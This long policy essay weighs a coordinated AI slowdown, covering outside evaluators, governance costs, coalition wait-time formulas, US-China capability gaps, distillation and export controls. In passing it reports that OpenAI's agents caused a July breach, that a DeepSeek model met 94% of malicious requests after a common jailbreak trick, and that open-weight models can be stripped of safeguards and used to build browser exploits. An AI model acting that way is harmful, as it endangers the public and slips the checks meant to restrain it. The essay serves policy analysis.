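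Three weeks later METR published two reports drawing on extensive private data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside evaluator was therefore able to publicly question a judgment that matters to the company.

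According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a sensible reason, especially for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but it means that readers, including competitors, can't check that evidence and have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

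Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

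Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that supervisors sit in banks only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills who works in the same building for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator whom Anthropic's funders pay just as well has an obvious reason to keep those funders happy. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed.

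These are good objections to the voluntary arrangement. Amodei's November proposal would make access a legal duty, so Anthropic could no longer withdraw it at will. The proposal wouldn't change the evaluators' friendships or pay, although Congress could address pay by charging developers a fee and having a public agency hire the evaluators. Until then, a slowdown would have the same weakness. If OpenAI's managers doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, they will also doubt METR's assurance that Anthropic is respecting a waiting period.

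### Why governance needs room to wait

The shared-cost argument treats a slowdown as an addition to governance, but governance may also work badly when developers have no room to wait.

Suppose an evaluator finds a fault in a company's new model that will take ten weeks to fix, and the company's nearest rival is six weeks behind. Stopping to fix it would put the company four weeks behind the rival, so its managers have a strong incentive to decide that the fault is minor. A legal power to block the release takes the decision away from them, but the pressure then falls on an official, who will hear that blocking the model gives the market to a competitor or the lead to China. Under that pressure, the official may rarely use the power.

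If all developers were moving at half their present speed, the rival would make only as much progress in ten weeks as it makes in five today, and the company would still be slightly ahead when it had fixed the fault. It could then act on a bad result without losing its lead, even though the law had not changed.

In their July letter, the employees asked for this kind of flexibility. In the text that Mowshowitz reprints, they say that society "may need the option to buy time", and a person can agree without having decided that AI is moving too fast.

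Fast AI development also weakens oversight. Leicht observes that it becomes hard to legislate if a bill takes longer to pass than a generation of models lasts. Some bills in Congress rely on regular reports from developers, and a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. If AI models quickly build their own successors, even embedded evaluators may struggle to tell whether the work is safe.

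Rules with fixed thresholds become outdated sooner when AI progress is faster. Amodei's June proposal would require tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after 16 months a developer could build an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing power and avoid the test. Regulators can define the threshold by capability instead, but METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that experts with access to the same data may disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

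Amodei has used similar reasoning to defend waiting. He argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks, because nobody knew what form those risks would take. But if rules come too late, AI may already be out of control. An agency that can adjust its rules partly avoids both problems. Amodei's proposed waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

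Flexible rules leave more to the judgment of officials, who can play favourites. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still let the government block models, because he thinks trusting companies to judge their own work is worse.

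If officials can be flexible, they might skip the general slowdown and stop only the developers whose models fail a test. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this would be a mistake. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because the evidence will be confusing and the commercial pressure heavy, he expects companies to get approval and continue dangerously.

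If Westover's criticism is right, the governance most useful for a slowdown is also the least reliable, which is a problem for the shared-cost argument. But the criticism is a better reason to slow down before the tests fail than to go without tests. Waiting periods and limits on computing power don't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

### Counting only the added cost

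The shared-cost argument can be written as a formula. Let *B* be the benefit of the delay and *K* its added cost. Let *V* be the value of governance after subtracting what governance itself costs, and let *q* be the chance that governments build it. Without a slowdown, the expected value is *q* × *V*. With one, people also gain *B* and pay *K*, and the attempt to slow down may change *q*. The difference between the two is

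net value = *B* − *K* + (change in *q*) × *V*.

The cost of the governance doesn't appear separately because people pay it in both cases.

Suppose governance costs 70 and is needed whether or not developers slow down. Slowing adds another 30 and brings a benefit of 45, so it is worth 15 more than it costs. A critic who compared the benefit with the combined cost of 100 would wrongly reject the slowdown, because cancelling it would save only 30.

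The result can easily change if the campaign for a slowdown affects the chance of getting any governance. If *V* is 200, the possibilities look like this:

| Effect on the chance of governance | *B* − *K* | (Change in *q*) × *V* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +15 | 0 | +15 |
| Falls by 0.1 | +15 | −20 | −5 |
| Rises by 0.1 | +15 | +20 | +35 |

A fall of just 0.075 would cancel the gain. Endangering governance does more harm the more valuable governance is, so people who think it is essential have the most reason to worry about the politics of slowing down.

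The formula leaves out the argument about room to wait, by which a slowdown could raise the value of governance as well as change its likelihood. If *q* stays at 0.5 and slower development raises *V* from 200 to 220, the slowdown is worth another 10. Nobody has estimated any of these quantities for real policies, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which quantities people are arguing about.

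It also shows that the argument can fail when most of the machinery is shared but most of the cost isn't. Tests, audits and evaluators mostly require salaries and computing time. A slowdown can also make a developer lose its lead, postpone its revenue and delay new medicines, and sharing inspection doesn't reduce those losses. Suppose the added cost of 30 consists of 10 for extra inspection and 20 for those losses. If the losses turn out to be 60, the added cost rises to 70 and the slowdown has a net loss of 25, even though seven-eighths of the machinery is still shared.

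Coordinating a slowdown may also face legal obstacles. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one difficulty. Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. A law that imposed the same speed limit on every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

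### "Needed" does not mean "certain"

People can agree that governance is necessary and still fail to build it. Stanton reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, and thinks a veto-proof bipartisan majority is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate on safety.

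If governance may never arrive, we can't assume it will cover part of a slowdown's cost. Suppose, in the invented example, that a slowdown requires 40 of the 70 that governance would cost, and that this 40 becomes an added cost of the slowdown if governments do nothing. With a 50% chance of governance, the expected added cost is 30 plus half of 40, or 50, which exceeds the benefit of 45. Before counting any effect on *q*, the slowdown breaks even only if the chance of governance is at least 62.5%.

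This is slightly too pessimistic, because even if a slowdown had to pay for its own tests and inspectors, ordinary governance could also use them, including after the slowdown ended.

The chance also varies widely by kind of governance. Three states already require developers to disclose safety information. Some companies have let in embedded evaluators, and the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. No federal power to stop training exists. A slowdown could make some use of public disclosures, but it would depend much more on inspection and enforcement, which are less certain.

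### Does a push to slow down help or hurt modest rules?

A campaign for a slowdown could easily provoke opposition to testing and audits. A senator who might have voted for risk assessments could vote against a bill that also slows American AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that many opponents of the July letter ignored its distinction between preparing to slow down and doing it. He says some treat even laying the groundwork for an international agreement as tyranny. If a modest request gets that response, it is reasonable to fear that a law with speed limits would provoke stronger opposition.

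Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's five principles have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. This is weak evidence about *q* because the reception was to all five principles together. Critics may have disliked the speed limits, the testing, or an AI company's chief executive proposing rules for his competitors.

However, the letter attracted wide support among employees, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz thinks this was possible because the wording let people sign without wanting a slowdown now. Proposing a slowdown can also make audits look moderate by comparison, though nobody has shown that this is happening in Congress.

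Leicht has a stronger reason to think that work on slowing down will help. He expects politicians to try to slow AI in the near future, perhaps after further incidents, whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. If nobody has, he thinks they will use blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models. That would give people who like AI and dislike regulation a reason to support careful preparation. The argument depends on his forecast, and he describes the present consensus for pacing as fragile.

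The public's reaction also matters. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) complains that people she knows regard the public as a wild god whom it would be dangerous to wake. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. If she is right about the public, an open campaign to slow down is more likely to raise *q* than to lower it. These are impressions that she says she wrote very quickly, but they fit Parthasarathy's reading of the midterm elections, which is that voters are unhappy about AI.

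Congress could reduce the risk of losing oversight along with speed limits by putting them in separate bills. If the speed limits failed, the testing and evaluators might survive. The disadvantage is that legislators could pass the easier bill and never return to the harder one. Which approach is better depends on how likely oversight is to pass by itself. Adding speed limits puts a lot at risk if oversight is nearly certain to pass, but little if it has almost no chance.

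### Do the rules favour the companies that propose them?

The companies asking for these rules also stand to gain from some of them. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic is ahead in the race and is preparing to go public. It wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out, so its competitors would have to change more than it would. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The company's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause gives that prediction some support.

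Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a similar position. He thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf wants existing powers used more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

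Critics who are friendlier to business worry instead that the rules will be too strong. Palihapitiya objects that Amodei's argument would "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has warned that the rules could create an oligopoly. Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud to back it, so the rules he criticises might make him richer.

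Stricter enforcement would satisfy Karpf and make things worse for Palihapitiya. A law that covered only frontier models would spare most small companies, which partly answers the worry about oligopoly, but it would help open-weight developers near the frontier less. A company that sells access to its model can switch it off if a test later reveals a danger, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore probably treat open-weight models more strictly, which would benefit companies that keep their models closed.

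Amodei answers some of this. He agrees that nobody should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves, and wants the rules to bind every frontier developer because a single defector could endanger the public. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he adds that a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, which make it harder for a company to shape a weak federal law and then use it to avoid stricter state rules and lawsuits. Both men also think liability alone is not enough, unlike those who would rely on the courts.

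Anthropic has also accepted some delays before its competitors had to. It postponed training its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day waiting period. These actions are fairly weak evidence that the company isn't purely seeking an advantage, since a company that is ahead loses little from a short delay.

Rules that favour incumbents reduce *V*, because governance shaped to suit the industry protects the public less. Industry support may also raise *q*, since a law that Anthropic and OpenAI both want is easier to pass. But much of this would happen without a slowdown. If Anthropic can shape the testing rules in its favour, it can do so whether or not Congress also limits the pace of AI development. It would be inconsistent to leave the cost of testing out of *K* but count the faults of testing against the slowdown.

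The speed limit itself gives the leading company one more advantage. If every company has to improve at the same reduced rate, a competitor can't overtake the leader by working harder. Congress could weaken this advantage by limiting only the most capable models, so that the companies behind could catch up. But some of those companies may be less careful than the leader, and opponents of a slowdown fear letting them catch up.

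## What happens when only some developers slow down

Developers who slow down together can wait only until the most advanced outsider catches up, so the time they gain depends on how far ahead they start and how fast that outsider moves. Supporters of partial coordination emphasize the time gained and opponents emphasize that outsiders catch up, but any estimate of the first has to account for the second.

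### How long can a group wait?

Suppose a group of developers leads the best outsider by *L* months and stops making its models more capable for *d* months. If the outsider worked entirely alone, it would advance by *d* months and the lead would shrink to *L* − *d*. But outsiders also learn from what the group is doing, by copying its models and reading its research. Let *f* be the share of the outsider's progress that comes from the group's current work. When the group stops, the outsider loses that share and advances by only (1 − *f*) × *d* months. The lead left is

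*L* − (1 − *f*) × *d*,

and the outsider catches up when *d* reaches *L* / (1 − *f*).

Nobody has measured *f*, so 0.25 is only an illustration. With that value, a group whose best outsider is one month behind can wait about 1.3 months. If that outsider joins and the next one is six months behind, the group can wait eight months.

If a second outsider were also one month behind, the limit would stay at 1.3 months until both had joined. The value of a new member therefore depends on who remains outside, and an agreement may achieve very little until every close rival has signed.

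Slowing without stopping makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts 16 months, compared with eight if the group stops completely. The group makes eight months of progress in those 16 months, so the delay is still eight months. A group that wants to keep some of its lead has to accept a shorter delay. To keep three months of its lead, it can stop for only four months.

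Slowing down can help less careful developers catch up without helping them build dangerous models sooner. Suppose the group would build some dangerous model in January and the outsider would follow in July. If the group stops for four months, it builds the model in May. The outsider, with less to copy, builds it in August. The outsider is now three months behind instead of six, but its dangerous model arrives a month later than it otherwise would have. Whether the pause was an improvement depends on how much one values the group's lead compared with delaying dangerous models.

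### How far behind the outsiders are

The leading American companies are very close to one another. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which of them is ahead depends on the task. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% at turning software flaws into working attacks, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview, and the two were almost level at rewriting programs in other languages.

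The lead also changes hands quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A leading company that stopped alone would probably lose its lead within weeks or a few months.

China's developers are further back, though estimates vary a lot. On the same index, which the research group Epoch AI runs, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about six months behind overall, roughly matching an OpenAI model from the previous December. In cybersecurity it was about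 four months behind, roughly matching an Anthropic model from February.

More recently, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (12 November), Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible gap of up to nine months.

Other sources put the gap close to zero. Most rely on ordinary benchmark scores or on Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI of Beijing released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which builds the parts of software that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* describes a gap of a couple of weeks and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks Kimi overturned the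 usual estimate of six to eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already described the gap between the top models as almost completely closed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at around 3%.

A 3% gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and on an old benchmark that every good model nearly passes, 3% could mean a long time. Kimi also did much worse on harder tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi never turned one into full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the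 best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi is still dangerous, though, because it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

For a decision about slowing down, the institutes' tests are better evidence than a ranking of web-design skills because they measure dangerous capabilities. But they are preliminary and cover only cybersecurity. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz assessed the model more broadly and put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. A gap of four to nine months fits most of the evidence. These estimates compare released models. American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their lead in research is probably longer than their lead in products. In September, for example, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

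The table shows the longest possible wait for several leads. The one-month lead is a made-up figure for a close American rival.

| Best developer left outside | Lead in months | Limit if *f* = 0 | Limit if *f* = 0.25 | Limit if *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close American rival | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Chinese developer, smallest gap in Epoch AI's data | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Chinese developer, average gap in Epoch AI's data | 7 | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |
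| Chinese developer, top of Wang's range | 9 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

In Amodei's second step, frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another, which would leave China's developers as the best outside the agreement. If *f* is 0.25, such an agreement could gain between about five months and a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Gaining one year would use up even a nine-month lead, and gaining two would require an 18-month lead, which is longer than any gap Epoch AI has recorded.

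### Dozens of Chinese developers

The United States has so few frontier AI companies that their chief executives could meet as a small group. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. New ones appear with little warning. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models.

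Without a deal with the Chinese government, adding one or two of these companies to an agreement would hardly lengthen the wait, because others are close behind.

DeepSeek may be an exception. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation of how Chinese developers keep catching up: DeepSeek gives away a base model that is close to the frontier, and the others make up the remaining gap with their own further training. If this is right, DeepSeek matters even in months when another Chinese company has the best model. Suppose DeepSeek joined and stopped publishing its new base models, and the other outsiders lost another quarter of their progress. Then *f* would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and a group with a six-month lead could wait 12 months instead of eight, even though the best outsider had not joined.

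Open-weight models also bring capabilities to people who couldn't build a frontier model. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

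People seldom mention that a partial slowdown here gives defenders less time to use a closed model before an open-weight model matches it. The makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. They could do this because a closed model found the flaws before an open-weight model of the same ability existed. In the earlier example, a four-month stop delays the open-weight model by one month but cuts this head start from six months to three. The frontier group could reduce this loss by giving defenders early access to whatever it has already built.

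### How much do outsiders copy?

*America First* points out that two popular beliefs don't fit together well: that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, and that Chinese companies advance mainly by imitating American models. If the second belief were entirely true, *f* would be 1, and a slowdown in the United States alone would slow the whole world without any treaty. If the first belief holds because Chinese companies need no help, *f* is close to zero and the lead lasts exactly *L* months. Someone can consistently believe that each is partly true, but then has to say roughly how much.

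Most of the argument about copying concerns *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It says this gives them nearly the same capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also see other explanations for the companies' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects that an accusation against three companies has grown into a story about China as a whole.

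*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation helps a model learn to reason at the start of its training, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Meituan trained LongCat entirely on Chinese chips, which is some evidence that Chinese developers can do a lot independently. But we can infer little from the chips about where LongCat's data came from.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, bought training environments, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants.

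*f* is smaller than the whole American contribution, because a slowdown removes only the improvements that would have come from newer American work. Smuggled chips would work just as well if American companies stopped training, and Chinese researchers could keep using the American models they already use to write code.

It may not remove even those right away. A developer six months behind could still be copying models that the leaders released last spring, with six more months of their work left to copy. So *f* would be close to zero at the start of a slowdown and would rise only as the outsider neared the frontier, and the lead would shrink faster in the early months than the formula implies. Once it caught up, the outsider would have nobody left to copy and might find it much harder to overtake the group than it was to catch up.

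China may not be trying very hard to overtake the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, it would keep its models one or two years behind American ones by smuggling chips and copying American advances, while trying to win on applications. The gap has turned out to be smaller than one or two years, but a country following this plan would still depend on another country making advances it could copy.

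### What outsiders gain

Outsiders copy the group, but they also gain customers, revenue and staff from it when it slows down. Let *g* be the extra speed this gives them. The limit on how long the group can wait becomes *L* / (1 − *f* + *g*). With a six-month lead, an *f* of 0.25 and a *g* of 0.1, the group can wait about seven months instead of eight. If *g* is larger than *f*, outsiders reach every level of capability sooner than they would have without the slowdown, and the objection that slowing helps less careful developers is right in both senses.

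Customers can switch developers quickly. Gul reports that the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of all use on OpenRouter within 12 months of releasing its first models. Four of the six most used models there in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But OpenRouter users have already chosen to shop around. Large companies switch less easily, and Anthropic says they have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed ones.

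Revenue helps an outsider only if it can spend the money on something that speeds up research. An American competitor could buy more chips. A Chinese company that isn't allowed to buy the best American chips would get less from the same revenue, so *g* is probably smaller for Chinese outsiders than for American ones. Turning revenue into data centres takes time, so the extra money would speed up outsiders' research less in a two-month slowdown than in a two-year one.

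Wang thinks money and computing power attract talented engineers, including many from China, to American companies. A frontier developer that cut its capability research might therefore lose some of its most ambitious staff, but it might also attract researchers who are worried about irresponsible development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought both it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly. Amodei says that thousands of people have applied to Anthropic, many of them because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to explain why to the companies they turned down.

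Influence is harder to put into the formula. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on other companies copying Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. If Anthropic slowed down and lost its lead, it would have less influence on other companies' safety practices, but it would also stop accelerating the field by being ahead.

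### Delaying releases and delaying research

A developer that delays releases loses customers but not necessarily its technical lead, because it can keep using the unreleased models for research. Outsiders can't distil a model without access to it, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models might even grow, though to everyone outside the company it would seem to shrink.

A developer that delays research gives up its technical lead but can keep selling its existing models. Its customers have no reason to leave until a developer that hasn't slowed down offers something better, which happens roughly when the lead runs out. The loss of market share therefore comes mostly at the end, whereas a delay in releases reduces market share from the start.

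*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum interval between each company's frontier releases, with the interval growing gradually. A company that did this alone would risk losing the advantage of being first, its hold on customers and investors' confidence. If every company did it, none would give up much. The proposal adds that Chinese companies might agree because they already trail by months, and a few weeks is small by comparison.

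If an agreement only sets a minimum interval between releases, a company could comply and still train three successors in private. It could then be much further ahead than anyone else knew, and outside experts would have fewer chances to notice a problem. An agreement that also limits research avoids this, but its members lose customers and their lead.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that progress is steady. With recursive self-improvement, an outsider would speed up as it approached the frontier, so the lead would shrink faster in the last months of a wait than in the first. Mowshowitz wrote of Kimi's gap that "the months are denser now". A six-month lead at the end of 2026 may represent more new capability than a 12-month lead did in 2023, in which case a group would lose more by giving it up.

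Stored-up progress would have the opposite effect, because the group could use it to recover part of its lead when it started again.

The formula also treats capability as one number. A Chinese developer could be two months behind in writing software and nine months behind in attacking computer networks, and the group would have to decide which gap matters. The formula also leaves out how outsiders react. They might slow down when they see others doing so, or spend more to take advantage of the slowdown, and either reaction could matter more than the exact value of *f*.

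A partial agreement also leaves the outsiders' own models as dangerous as before. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes this point about governance in general. A biological weapon designed with AI threatens people in every country, whether or not their governments belong to the coalition. Inspectors also need to see the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition. Ryan would therefore begin work on a broader system now. This is a good argument that partial coordination is not enough, but it doesn't show that it is useless. A biological weapon designed with a member's model would be just as deadly, and members can prevent their own models from being used this way without anybody else's permission.

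### The case for staying ahead

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the simplest version of the case against slowing down. Axios quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Amodei made much the same argument before he called for a slowdown, and in an interview with ChinaTalk he called it "absolutely correct".

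In May, Anthropic argued at greater length that whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for everyone, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems for surveillance, repression and war. Anthropic said that if a Chinese company had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. It also thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety when the United States is well ahead.

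There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic also cites a CAISI finding that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with such tricks, but never refused to build working attacks when the request wasn't phrased maliciously. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

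American companies are not all careful either. OpenAI's agents caused the July breach, and Coxon said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. The evidence supports the claim that the average Chinese developer has weaker safeguards against misuse. It is much weaker evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence, because nobody has shown how to do that.

Anthropic's paper also warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments afraid to regulate. If so, the United States should want a large lead. But a group that slows down until its lead is gone creates this kind of race, and would have to make its most dangerous decisions when a competitor has caught up. This is a strong reason to end the slowdown well before the lead runs out.

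### Is it a victory to be first?

The usual reply to Bessent is Grace's point that winning this race could kill the winner. *China won't win the AI race* describes the competitors as racing for "the privilege of killing everyone". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

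Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is supposed to achieve. He argues that nobody has explained how a slightly better model becomes military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

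An example with invented numbers shows how much this dispute depends on the probabilities assumed. Suppose a careful group has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 40% if a less careful outsider gets there first. The overall risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%, or 22%. Now suppose that slowing down cuts the careful group's risk to 12% but lowers its chance of being first to 80%. The overall risk falls to 17.6%, so slowing down is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if the group's chance of being first fell below about 64%.

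Someone who shares Bessent's view might count any victory by the outsider as a catastrophe. On that view, the overall risk is 28% without the slowdown and 29.6% with it, so slowing is a slight mistake. But even this person should accept a wait short enough to leave the group with a 90% chance of being first, because the risk would fall to 20.8%. The fear of losing to China is therefore a good argument against waiting too long, but it is an argument against waiting at all only if the lead is already negligible or the safety work would achieve nothing.

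### Making the lead last longer

A group can also try to gain time by increasing its lead or slowing down the outsiders. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its limits on the sale of advanced chips. On behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

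The difference in computing power between the United States and China is large. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

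Chinese companies get around the controls in two ways. Some smuggle chips, and US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Others rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because US export law covers chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic believes that if governments closed these gaps and stopped large-scale distillation, the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With an *f* of 0.25, that lead would allow a wait of 16 to 32 months, which covers Amodei's year or two.

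Slowing the outsiders has a similar effect. If *f* is 0.25, an outsider moves at three-quarters of its normal speed while the group waits. If tighter controls reduced that to half speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months instead of eight.

The Asia Society's essay disputes that controls can preserve a lead. It says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was steadily tightening controls, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. CAISI and Epoch AI measure a larger gap, but it has probably narrowed since 2023. This doesn't show that the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed further without them, and executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. But the narrowing makes it less likely that a few more restrictions would quickly triple the lead. Anthropic's forecast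 of a 12 to 24 month lead also deserves some caution, because the company has a commercial interest in restrictions on its competitors.

Better security may help sooner. If a spy copies the group's best model, the group loses almost all of its lead in a day, however few chips the outsider has. Anthropic wants companies to share what they learn about distillation attacks with each other and with the government, and since September 2025 it has refused to sell to any company with majority Chinese ownership. These measures limit what outsiders can copy while the group is still advancing, so the group has a longer lead when a slowdown starts. They also make *f* smaller, because an outsider that already relies less on the group's work loses less when the group stops.

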